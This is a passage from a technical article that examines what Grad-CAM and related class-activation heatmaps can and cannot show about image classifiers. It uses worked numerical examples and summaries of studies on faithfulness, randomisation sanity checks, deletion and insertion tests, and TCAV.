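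Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, tests for this problem with the cat-and-dog photograph. The class that a ResNet-18 ranks as least likely for this image is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. A good map for the orchid should avoid both animals. Cai reports problematic maps from several methods related to Grad-CAM, including LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++.

A confident prediction can also come with a poor map. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 correctly labelled a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Grad-CAM marked the animal when Cai computed the map from the class score, but not from the probability. Using the probability subtracts a probability-weighted average of all the classes' weights from the target class's weights. When the target class has nearly all the probability, the two almost cancel. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in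 Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports that some Grad-CAM software uses probabilities, so readers can't rule out this cause without checking the code.

### Four blue cells

The four blue cells in the worked example are blue for different reasons. Suppose the target class is "boxer", the first feature map responds to dogs' muzzles and the second to cats' whiskers. Their weights are +0.5 and −0.5. In the version of the network with global average pooling, the score for "boxer" is 1. The last column of the table gives the score after setting both of a cell's feature values to zero.

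| Blue cell | Muzzle | Whiskers | Raw value | Score without the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Bottom middle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top right cell holds weak evidence against "boxer" because the whiskers in it outweigh some sign of a muzzle. The bottom left cell holds strong evidence against "boxer", and without it the score would be two and a half times as high. Only the red cell affects the score more. The green cell, with a raw value of 1, affects the score less than the bottom left cell, although a reader of the coloured map would assume it affects the score more.

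In the bottom middle cell, support and opposition cancel, so emptying the whole cell would not change the score. Removing only the whiskers would raise it by 0.5, and removing only the muzzle would lower it by 0.5. The bottom right cell has no activation in either feature map. It is the only one of the four that comes close to "little to no attention", although the network still tested it for both patterns.

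Kim and colleagues test CAM against a principle called sensitivity, which requires a map to be zero exactly where changing the input would not change the output. CAM violates this principle because it sets cells with negative values to zero. Weak support can also look blue if it is small compared with the map's peak.

"Evidence against" also needs care, because it refers to the class score and not to the probability. Suppose someone modifies the invented network so that it adds the total of the whisker map, which is 6 here, to the score of every class. No probability changes, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But the gradient in every cell of the whisker map rises by 1, so the map's weight goes from −0.5 to +0.5. The raw map becomes

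$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the bottom left cell, previously the strongest evidence against "boxer", turns orange.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with an altered convolutional network. The alteration badly distorted Grad-CAM maps that should have located a soccer ball, but it didn't change the network's probabilities or the maps computed from them. Few readers will encounter a network altered this way, but training to match labels constrains only the differences between class scores, so zero in a raw map is not guaranteed to be a natural boundary between support and opposition.

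### What the ReLU hides

The ReLU makes sense for finding the dog and ignoring the cat, but it removes the negative cells, which are needed to account for the score. In the worked example, the score of 1 is the sum of the positive cells, which add up to 3, and the negative cells, which add up to −2, but the coloured map includes only the positive cells.

Cai considers it reasonable to highlight only the cells with positive values, because those cells raise the score. But Cai also notes that some regions may lower it, which suggests that the original explanation is the map before the ReLU. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which compared other kinds of saliency map, had already supported keeping the signs. It left out maps that use the gradient's absolute value, because these cannot separate positive from negative evidence.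 One method assumed that images contain no negative evidence, and the paper found this to be false for the tasks it studied.

When no raw value is positive, the ReLU sets them all to zero and the heatmap is entirely blue. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) attributes such heatmaps to feature maps with negative weights, which lower the raw values most where they respond most strongly. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) reports blank Grad-CAM heatmaps for some test items and excludes them from the analysis as uninformative.

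According to *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022), several implementations called Grad-CAM discard negative values earlier in the calculation than standard Grad-CAM does, by keeping only the positive gradients. In the invented network with global average pooling, this would remove the whisker map, because all its gradients are negative. The raw map would be half the muzzle map, with rows (2, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0). The top right cell, which counts against "boxer" in standard Grad-CAM, would show weak support.

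### Counterfactual maps and signed colours

Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed a map for the evidence that the ReLU normally removes. To make a counterfactual map, they reverse the sign of every gradient and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. The map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the target class. In the worked example, reversing the signs and applying the ReLU gives

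$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 1.5 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom left cell is now red and the top right cell light blue, so strong and weak opposition no longer look the same. The cell where the evidence cancels and the cell with no activation remain deep blue.

A counterfactual map is scaled to its own maximum, so its red is not comparable with the red of the ordinary map. In this example, red stands for 1.5 in the counterfactual map and 2 in the ordinary map. The counterfactual map is also a prediction of how removing a region would affect the score, based on gradients that describe small changes. In the invented network, which uses global average pooling, the prediction is exact at the last convolutional layer. To test it in VGG-16, someone would have to cover the region and see whether the score rises.

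A heatmap can show both support and opposition if the software skips the ReLU and uses a signed colour scale, such as one that runs from blue through white to red. White must stand for zero, and both ends of the scale must be equally far from it. In the worked example, the cell with 2 would be red, 1 paler red, the two zeros white, −0.5 pale blue and −1.5 strong blue. The caption must tell readers who are used to the jet colour scale that blue means opposition here.

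Stretching jet from the lowest value to the highest works less well because the colour of zero then depends on the extremes. Zero is turquoise in the worked example but could be yellow in another map. No signed scale can separate cancellation from inactivity, since both give exactly zero. Telling them apart requires adding up the positive and negative contributions separately. In the worked example, the bottom middle cell has +0.5 and −0.5, and the bottom right cell has no contributions.

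The signs are less reliable in networks without global average pooling. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM either keeps all the signs in a feature map or reverses them all, depending on the sign of the map's averaged weight. If the gradients within that map differ in sign, some cells can get the wrong sign.

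### Redundant evidence

A classifier might give "dog" a score of 10 if it finds ears, a tail or both, and 0 if it finds neither. If a photograph shows both, covering only the ears or only the tail leaves the score at 10. Covering both drops it to 0. Covering one region at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

If a network can recognize an animal by either its ears or its tail, a red region may be unnecessary for the result and a blue one may be sufficient for it. Suppose one feature map responds to ears and another to tails. If the network uses only the larger of the two signals, only that signal has a gradient. When the tail's signal is slightly stronger, the tail would be red and the ears blue, although the ears alone would have been enough. If the network instead adds the signals and caps the total, and the sum is well over the cap, a small change to either signal has no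 effect on the result. Both gradients would then be zero, and the whole map would be blue.

Cai analyses maps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. It adds the members one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each raises the total. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 10 if it sees either the ears or the tail. Whichever comes first adds 10 and the other adds 0, so each gets 5 on average. A classifier that needs both would also give each of them 5, since whichever comes second adds 10. The two classifiers would get the same map, so a single number per region cannot show whether covering the ears would leave the score unchanged or reduce it to 0.

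Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute, because a 14 by 14 grid has about 10⁵⁹ possible combinations of cells. Cai shows that approximating the class score with a linear function of the feature values makes the calculation easy. The result is HiResCAM, which is the same as Grad-CAM for the last convolutional layer of a network with global average pooling. But a linear function can't represent redundancy between cells, because each cell adds the same amount to the score whatever else is present.

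Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, uses a curved approximation that allows for some interaction between cells. The change made little difference in one of Cai's tests, which measured how much a ResNet-18's confidence fell when only the highlighted evidence remained. The average drop was 18.71% for ShapleyCAM and 18.73% for Grad-CAM. Interactions may matter little in ordinary photographs, or the test may not be sensitive enough to detect them.

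Features can look redundant in the probability even when their contributions to the score simply add. Suppose the ears and the tail each contribute 5 to the score for "dog", and the only other class has a score of 0. The probability of "dog" is then 99.995%. Covering the ears halves the score but lowers the probability only to 99.3%, so someone who looked only at the probability would think the ears hardly mattered.

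### Reading the colours

The table applies to maps computed from a class score and drawn in the jet colormap with negative values removed. The last row applies to counterfactual maps drawn the same way.

| Colour | Permitted inference | Tempting but invalid inference |
|---|---|---|
| Red region | The weighted sum for the target class peaks here, in this image and at this layer | The network is confident, or it needs this region |
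| Equally red regions in two maps | Each region is the peak of its own map | The evidence is equally strong in both |
| Green or yellow region | The value is positive but below the map's peak | The region matters more than any blue region |
| Blue region | The value is negative, zero, or small compared with the peak | The network ignored the region |
| Entirely blue map | No cell has a positive value | The network did not recognise the object |
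| Red region in a counterfactual map | The evidence against the target class peaks here | Removing the region will change the label |

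## Whether the highlighted regions are the ones the classifier used

Researchers often assume that a Grad-CAM map shows what a classifier relied on. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd in field photographs, and it labelled 99.52% of the test images correctly. They concluded from its Grad-CAM maps that the predictions rest on the diseased parts of the plants and not on the background. They reason that if a network separated the classes by soil or lighting, its maps would highlight areas outside the lesions. This assumes that the maps are faithful, because an unfaithful map could colour the lesion red even though the score came from the soil.

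Evidence that the classifier used the highlighted regions has to come from the network's calculations, or from experiments that alter the network or the photograph. Comparing the map with the lesions measures whether it matches what people consider relevant (human alignment), not whether it shows what the classifier used (faithfulness). Draelos and Carin argue that nobody can draw the correct map by hand, because anyone who understood the network well enough to outline the regions it used would not need a map.

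### What averaging does to the map

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement, multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k$$

The two methods differ when the gradients vary within a feature map. Take the two feature maps of the worked example again:

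$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that the invented network now ends in one fully connected layer, with a separate learned weight for every cell of every feature map and no constant term. The gradient in each cell is then simply that cell's learned weight. Let the gradients for $A^1$ be

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

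and let those for $A^2$ be −0.5 everywhere. The gradients for $A^1$ still average 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the same raw map as before. HiResCAM gives a different one:

$$\text{Grad-CAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -1.5 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{HiResCAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 \\ -1.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM's reddest cell is in the top left corner, where the first feature map has its highest value, 4. But the network multiplies that 4 by zero, so the cell contributes nothing to the class score. The class score is 1, and the last column of the table shows the score when both feature values in a cell are set to zero.

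| Cell | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Score without the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Top middle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Top right | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Bottom middle | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Emptying a cell lowers the score by exactly its HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM's values match that drop for only two of the six cells. They add up to the correct score, 1, only because of the numbers chosen in this example. A real network could learn weights like these if a muzzle predicted the label when it was in the middle of a training photograph but not when it was in the corner.

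To compare the methods on photographs, Draelos and Carin used variants of two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, that end in one fully connected layer. In one photograph, Grad-CAM's map for "potted plant" marked only the plant, while HiResCAM's showed that other parts of the picture had contributed too. But when crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which was which, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be the larger one for 16 of the 20 classes. For the ResNet, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the outlines of the objects slightly better (31.8% against 29.1%), so choosing a method by its overlap with objects would have meant picking the less faithful one.

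The error can also make a network appear to have used irrelevant regions when it used relevant ones. In examples from chest scans, HiResCAM indicated that a network had used the lungs to detect two lung abnormalities. For the same network and scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues calculated how much information the averaging discards. A gradient measures how much the class score changes when one value in a feature map changes slightly. HiResCAM uses these gradients unaltered, while Grad-CAM replaces all the gradients in a feature map with their average. This amounts to using one flat spatial pattern, rescaled for each feature map, so it can't fit the gradients better than the best single pattern rescaled in the same way. On real images, even that best pattern captured only 30–35% of the gradients' total squared size, so Grad-CAM must miss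 at least 65%. The heatmap may be less distorted than this figure suggests, because a wrong gradient has no effect in a cell where the feature value is zero.

### Where HiResCAM's guarantee holds

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is faithful for one family of networks, those in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The proof is short. The class score in such a network is

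$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k\sum_i\sum_j w_{ijk}^c\,A_{ij}^k$$

where $w_{ijk}^c$ is the learned weight for one cell of one feature map and $b_c$ is a constant. The gradient for that cell is $w_{ijk}^c$, so HiResCAM multiplies exactly the same pairs of numbers that the network multiplies to get the score. Each cell of the HiResCAM map is that cell's share of the sum.

The proof covers only the last convolutional layer and doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. For these networks, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight the regions the classifier used. In 2020, Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that was both reliably class-specific and provably faithful for every convolutional network.

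Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree when the feature maps feed directly into global average pooling, as they do at the end of ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, because the gradients within each feature map are then equal. If a single fully connected layer follows the pooling, Grad-CAM also shares HiResCAM's guarantee.

This agreement depends on the choice of layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested EfficientNets, which also end in global average pooling, but computed their maps from the output of the last convolution, before the activation function that precedes the pooling. The activation function changes the gradient by a different amount in each cell, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM gave different results. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore has to check both the type of network and which grid the software reads.

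### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct map is known in advance. They removed the last pooling step from the VGG-16 design, so the fully connected layers received feature maps with 14 rows of 14 cells. They then fixed at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer, so only the top five rows can affect the score.

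The network can still use most of the photograph, because each cell in the top five rows responds to a patch that extends well below it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back to the pixels and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect any class score.

They trained the network on ImageNet, where its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation images and its top five predictions included the correct class for 87.0%. The same network without the blocked connections reached 71.5% and 90.4%. They suggest that the drop in accuracy was small because most ImageNet photographs show the object in the centre. Other researchers had already retrained networks specifically to make Grad-CAM unreliable, but this network was trained normally and is a reasonably good classifier.

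The test used two sets of 100 images, with one image for each of the same 100 kinds of animal. In the first set, STACK-MIX, the top 170 pixel rows come from one ImageNet photograph and the 54-row strip at the bottom comes from another of the same class. The join is obvious, so the second set, STACK-GEN, uses images from an image generator. Each shows one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, cropped so that the lower animal is mostly in the strip. A faithful map would leave the strip blank in every image.

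They measured the colour in the strip by dividing the strip's norm by that of the whole enlarged map, where a norm is the square root of the sum of the squared map values. A blank strip gives 0%, and a map with the same value everywhere would give 49%, the square root of 0.24. The table lists the averages for all eight methods tested.

| Method | What weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
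|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | The score when the feature map masks the photograph | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | The fall in score without the feature map | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | The average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | The average gradient, with strong cells counting more | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | A weighted average of the positive gradients | 28.8% | 28.5% |
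| Opti-CAM | A search for weights that keep the score high | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | The main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Because the ratio uses squares, a map that scores 22.7% has about 5% of its total squared value in the strip. Most of Grad-CAM's colour was therefore in the part of the picture that the network could use. Still, a reader who saw a warm patch on the lower animal would wrongly think that the animal had supported the prediction, when this network cannot use that part of the picture.

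The likely cause is that a feature map has the same weight in every row. If a feature map responds to fur and the upper animal's fur raises the score, its weight is positive, and the heatmap also highlights the lower animal's fur. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, but they have the same fault because they also give each feature map a single weight.

HiResCAM scored zero because the blocked connections make the gradients in the bottom nine rows zero. That score doesn't show that the rest of the HiResCAM map is right, and the guarantee doesn't apply because the network has three fully connected layers.

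HiResCAM also had a drawback. Its map was blank in all nine blocked rows of cells, and after enlargement the blank area covered 61% of the image. The network cannot use the bottom 24% of the image, but the other 37% that was blank can affect the score and includes the centre of the photograph. Information from there reaches the score through cells higher up, and HiResCAM colours the positions of those cells. A blue region in a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the pixels underneath. The guarantee applies to cells of the last grid, and each cell depends on a much wider patch of the image than its own position.

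Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler network with random weights, whose single fully connected layer doesn't use the bottom half of the feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's value, averaged over the random weights, is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the unused half. A positive average is not very surprising, because the ReLU removes negative values, so the average is positive whenever the raw value is sometimes positive. The theorem also gives a minimum for the average, and this minimum grows with the brightness of the patch. The theorem covers only untrained networks, so the evidence for trained ones comes from the experiment.

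Few real networks have a strip of the image that they cannot use at all, but the same error can occur in Grad-CAM, to a lesser degree, wherever later layers treat a feature differently depending on where it appears in the image. It cannot occur at the end of a ResNet, because pooling treats all positions alike.

### Randomising the weights

A map that depends on what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back through 17 blocks of layers. At each stage, they compared the maps with the originals. They also trained smaller networks on data with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared their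 maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

Grad-CAM passed the tests because its maps changed when the weights were random and became more fragmented after training on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any classifier, yet can also produce output that looks like a convincing explanation.

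One of their measures, structural similarity, scores how alike two images look and was less favourable to Grad-CAM. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps from the randomised Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Smooth blobs may simply score as similar. Even so, whether a method passes can depend on how the tester compares the maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result also depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, a trained network should rely on the digit, but a random network may respond to it too because there is nothing else in the picture. The two networks' maps would then match even if the method were sound.

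Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, a network had to tell whether a digit was missing its bottom half. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the test in 2018, now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the combined picture it marked only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld tested Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients, not Grad-CAM, so their results don't invalidate Grad-CAM's earlier pass. But they suggest that the test may be so easy that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

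Newer results still show large differences between relatives of Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final classifying layer of a network for brain scans, then measured the rank correlation between the old and new maps, ignoring its sign. A rank correlation is 1 if two maps put the regions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.27 for HiResCAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM, 0.68 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.92 for LayerCAM, while Eigen-CAM's maps did not change at all. When they randomised deeper layers too, the differences between most of the gradient-based methods were small enough to be due to chance.

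LayerCAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 31% of the scans, compared with 20% for Grad-CAM and 25% for HiResCAM. A map can therefore peak inside the tumour more often while depending less on what the classifier learned.

Failing the test is a good reason not to use a method to study a particular network, at least if the correct map should have changed. Passing shows only that the weights influence the map. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, ran the test on a network that recognises hand signs. When they randomised the weights in the last stage and the classifying layers, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform. They conclude that the warm regions on the signers' hands come from the learned weights and not from edges in the picture. That follows, but the learned weights could still produce a warm region in the wrong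 place, as they did in the network with the unusable strip.

### Comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion tests

Changing the photograph gives more direct evidence of whether the classifier used a particular region. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the heatmaps with occlusion tests on 2,510 photographs of everyday scenes from the labelled dataset PASCAL VOC 2007. For each photograph, they covered different patches and computed the rank correlation between the resulting changes in score and the heatmap.

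The average correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. The older methods scored lower, at 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. The CAM figure must come from a different network, because CAM doesn't work on an unmodified VGG-16. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods.

Grad-CAM agreed with the occlusion tests better than its rivals did, but its correlation of 0.254 is much closer to no agreement than to perfect agreement. A reader who ranked the regions of a photograph by their Grad-CAM colour would often misjudge which one lowers the score most when covered. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation, but it failed the randomisation tests two years later.

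Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion test. Its result depends on patch size, and covering one region at a time misses redundant evidence.

### Deletion, insertion and average confidence drop

Deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, use a map's ranking of all the pixels. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines deletion as setting pixels to zero in steps, starting with the most highlighted, and insertion as starting from a blurred copy of the photograph and restoring the sharp pixels in the same order. After each step, the tester records the network's score for the original class, usually as a probability. The test result is the area under the curve of this score plotted against the share of pixels changed. A good map has a small deletion area, because the score falls early, and a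 large insertion area, because the score recovers early.

The worked example with one fully connected layer shows how deletion can expose the averaging fault. Removing the whole cell that is reddest in HiResCAM's heatmap lowers the score from 1 to −1, while removing the reddest cell in Grad-CAM's heatmap leaves it at 1, because that cell contributes nothing.

Ahmed and Syfullah used both tests to compare Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 of their hand-sign images. Grad-CAM++ is meant to locate objects better when several separate regions support a class. Its maps looked tidier, with compact warm regions on the fingers, while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and a little beyond, but Grad-CAM did better on both tests. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on 180 brain scans and 180 everyday photographs, and that HiResCAM did better than both.

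| Images | Test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs (Ahmed and Syfullah) | Deletion, lower is better | 0.081 | 0.110 | not tested |
| | Insertion, higher is better | 0.888 | 0.774 | not tested |
| Brain scans (Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues) | Deletion | 0.465 | 0.515 | 0.442 |
| | Insertion | 0.823 | 0.766 | 0.840 |
| Everyday photographs (Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues) | Deletion | 0.361 | 0.372 | 0.341 |
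| | Insertion | 0.837 | 0.821 | 0.854 |

Ahmed and Syfullah think Grad-CAM++ did worse because its compact maps leave out parts of the hand that the network uses. This may be true of their network, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the everyday photographs, the Grad-CAM++ maps were broader than Grad-CAM's and overlapped more with the boxes around the objects, but still scored slightly worse.

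To check that the Grad-CAM maps were meaningful, Ahmed and Syfullah also removed and restored pixels in random order. The deletion area was 0.211 and the insertion area was 0.605, both clearly worse than Grad-CAM's. They take this as confirmation that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on. The result does show that the network depends heavily on the region around the hand, but random order is a weak baseline. An outline of the hand drawn by someone who had never used the network would probably have beaten it too. A stronger control would be such an outline, or the map from a different network.

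They also measured the average confidence drop. The software multiplies the photograph by the map, which darkens the cool regions, and records what percentage of its original probability the class loses. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a 50% drop. The average drop was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for Grad-CAM++. The probability rose in 7.5% of the images with Grad-CAM and in 0.5% with Grad-CAM++.

This comparison favours broad maps, because they leave more of the picture visible. A map with the maximum value everywhere would leave the photograph unchanged and get a perfect drop of 0%, although it would explain nothing. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out the measure, citing earlier work that found a flaw in it. The gap between 53.71% and 97.40% is therefore weaker evidence than the deletion and insertion results, in which every map eventually removes or restores the same number of pixels.

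### Covered images are unlike training images

All these tests use pictures with grey squares or black holes, unlike the ordinary photographs the classifier was trained on. If the probability falls, the classifier may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may just respond badly to unfamiliar pictures.

The random control in the hand-sign experiment suggests how large this effect can be. Its deletion area was 0.211, the same as if the probability had stayed at 1 until about a fifth of the pixels were gone and then dropped straight to 0. A person could probably still read a hand sign with a random fifth of its pixels missing. Much of the drop in probability may therefore come from general damage to the picture, and Grad-CAM's deletion area of 0.081 presumably includes some of that effect too.

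The shape of the map affects the result too. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method, which combines a coarse and a fine grid, ranked first of ten on insertion for the brain scans but seventh on deletion. They explain that its maps are finely structured, so the deletion test removes scattered pixels, which spoils a picture less than removing one solid patch. They also trust deletion less for brain scans than for everyday photographs, because the fine texture of the tissue matters to the diagnosis and a blank patch destroys it. They have an interest in defending their own method, but the explanation is plausible, and their maps did much better on deletion in everyday photographs.

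The tester's choices can change the outcome. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the size of the patches, what replaces the missing pixels, and whether the tester follows the predicted class or the true one. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore repeats its tests with two kinds of replacement and combines the results by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. If a map scores well with black pixels but badly with blurred ones, the scores reflect the replacement more than the map.

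One remedy is to fill the gap with something that resembles the training images, as a test called ROAD tries to do. Another is to remove the highlighted pixels from all the images and retrain the network, so that gaps are no longer unusual. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that when Hooker and colleagues did this, several saliency methods did little better than a random ranking. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use whatever evidence is left. The result measures how much useful information the highlighted pixels contained, but the original network may have used other information.

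Even a perfectly realistic replacement would only partly answer the question. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a large insertion area shows that the restored pixels are enough to produce the score, at least when they are restored in that order. The network may still compute that score differently than it did from the full photograph. Insertion and deletion also don't measure whether a map separates one class from a similar one, as *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes. If a network recognises both huskies and malamutes by the face, covering the face will lower the score for either breed. A map that highlights the face can therefore do well on both tests without showing why the network chose "husky".

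## What a highlighted region leaves open: which feature, and why this class

Suppose a faithful map for "husky" highlights the dog's face. The map doesn't show whether the network responded to the colour of the eyes, the pattern of the fur or the shape of the muzzle. It also doesn't show why the network chose "husky" and not "malamute". A heatmap gives only locations, and readers tend to supply the feature and the comparison themselves.

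### Location and feature

A red region over a bird's head could come from the bird's colour, its texture, the shape of its beak or a watermark in the same place. Suppose a network has three feature maps that all have the value 4 in the cell over a parrot's head. One responds to green plumage, one to curved beaks and one to a photographer's watermark. If any one of these maps has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have a weight of 0, the cell's raw value is 2. The cell can look the same in all three cases, but a black-and-white copy would disrupt only the network that uses plumage, and cropping out the watermark would disrupt only the network that uses the watermark.

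Grad-CAM computes how much each feature map contributes to the heatmap, but the heatmap shows only the total. At each cell of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, that total is the sum of 512 products, one for each feature map. A program could list the largest products instead, but the feature maps have no labels, and a person can easily guess wrong about what one responds to, as with Zeiler and Fergus's feature map that turned out to respond to grass.

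Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that, although Grad-CAM easily locates the cat in their cat-and-dog photograph, the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network predicts "tiger cat" in particular. Their remedy, Guided Grad-CAM, adds the stripes and pointed ears. That detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, which failed the randomisation tests, so visible stripes are only weak evidence that the network used them.

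The feature may lie outside the red cell. Because of VGG-16's filters and pooling steps, each cell of the last convolutional layer depends on a square of 196 by 196 pixels, in a photograph of only 224 by 224. Pixels near the middle of the square usually have more influence than those near its edge, but the branch below the bird's head can still contribute to the value of a red cell over the head.

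### The captioned photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from saliency maps which of two kinds of evidence a network relies on. They printed a caption, such as "cab", in each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber. They then trained four networks on these photographs, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. They tested each network on photographs without captions, where it could do well only by using the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

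Fifty people, recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, then judged maps from two of the networks, one trained with captions that were always right and the other with captions that were always random. Each person saw maps from only one network. In each of six tasks, they looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

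From the maps, people correctly identified the more important kind of evidence 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, when the network had been trained with correct captions, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more. When it had been trained with random captions, they saw no clear difference, although those captions carried no information about the label.

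Kim and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, not Grad-CAM. Both methods compute a value for every pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients while the picture changes step by step from a blank image to the photograph, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies. Such maps often trace sharp edges, and printed letters have plenty of them, which may have misled people. Grad-CAM's smoother maps might have separated the caption from the cab more clearly, so the 52% doesn't measure how well people would do with Grad-CAM. But the task was easier than the parrot example because the caption and the cab were mostly in different places, whereas even a perfect map of locations can't separate colour from shape when they share one region.

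Kim and colleagues propose starting from the feature instead. Their method, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), needs a set of example pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their values in one layer of the network. This gives a direction $v$ in which the values move as a picture becomes more "striped". For each photograph of a zebra, the software then computes

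$$D = \nabla S_c \cdot v$$

where $\nabla S_c$ is the list of gradients of the "zebra" score with respect to the values in that layer. If $D$ is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive $D$. Any set of pictures gives some direction, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5.

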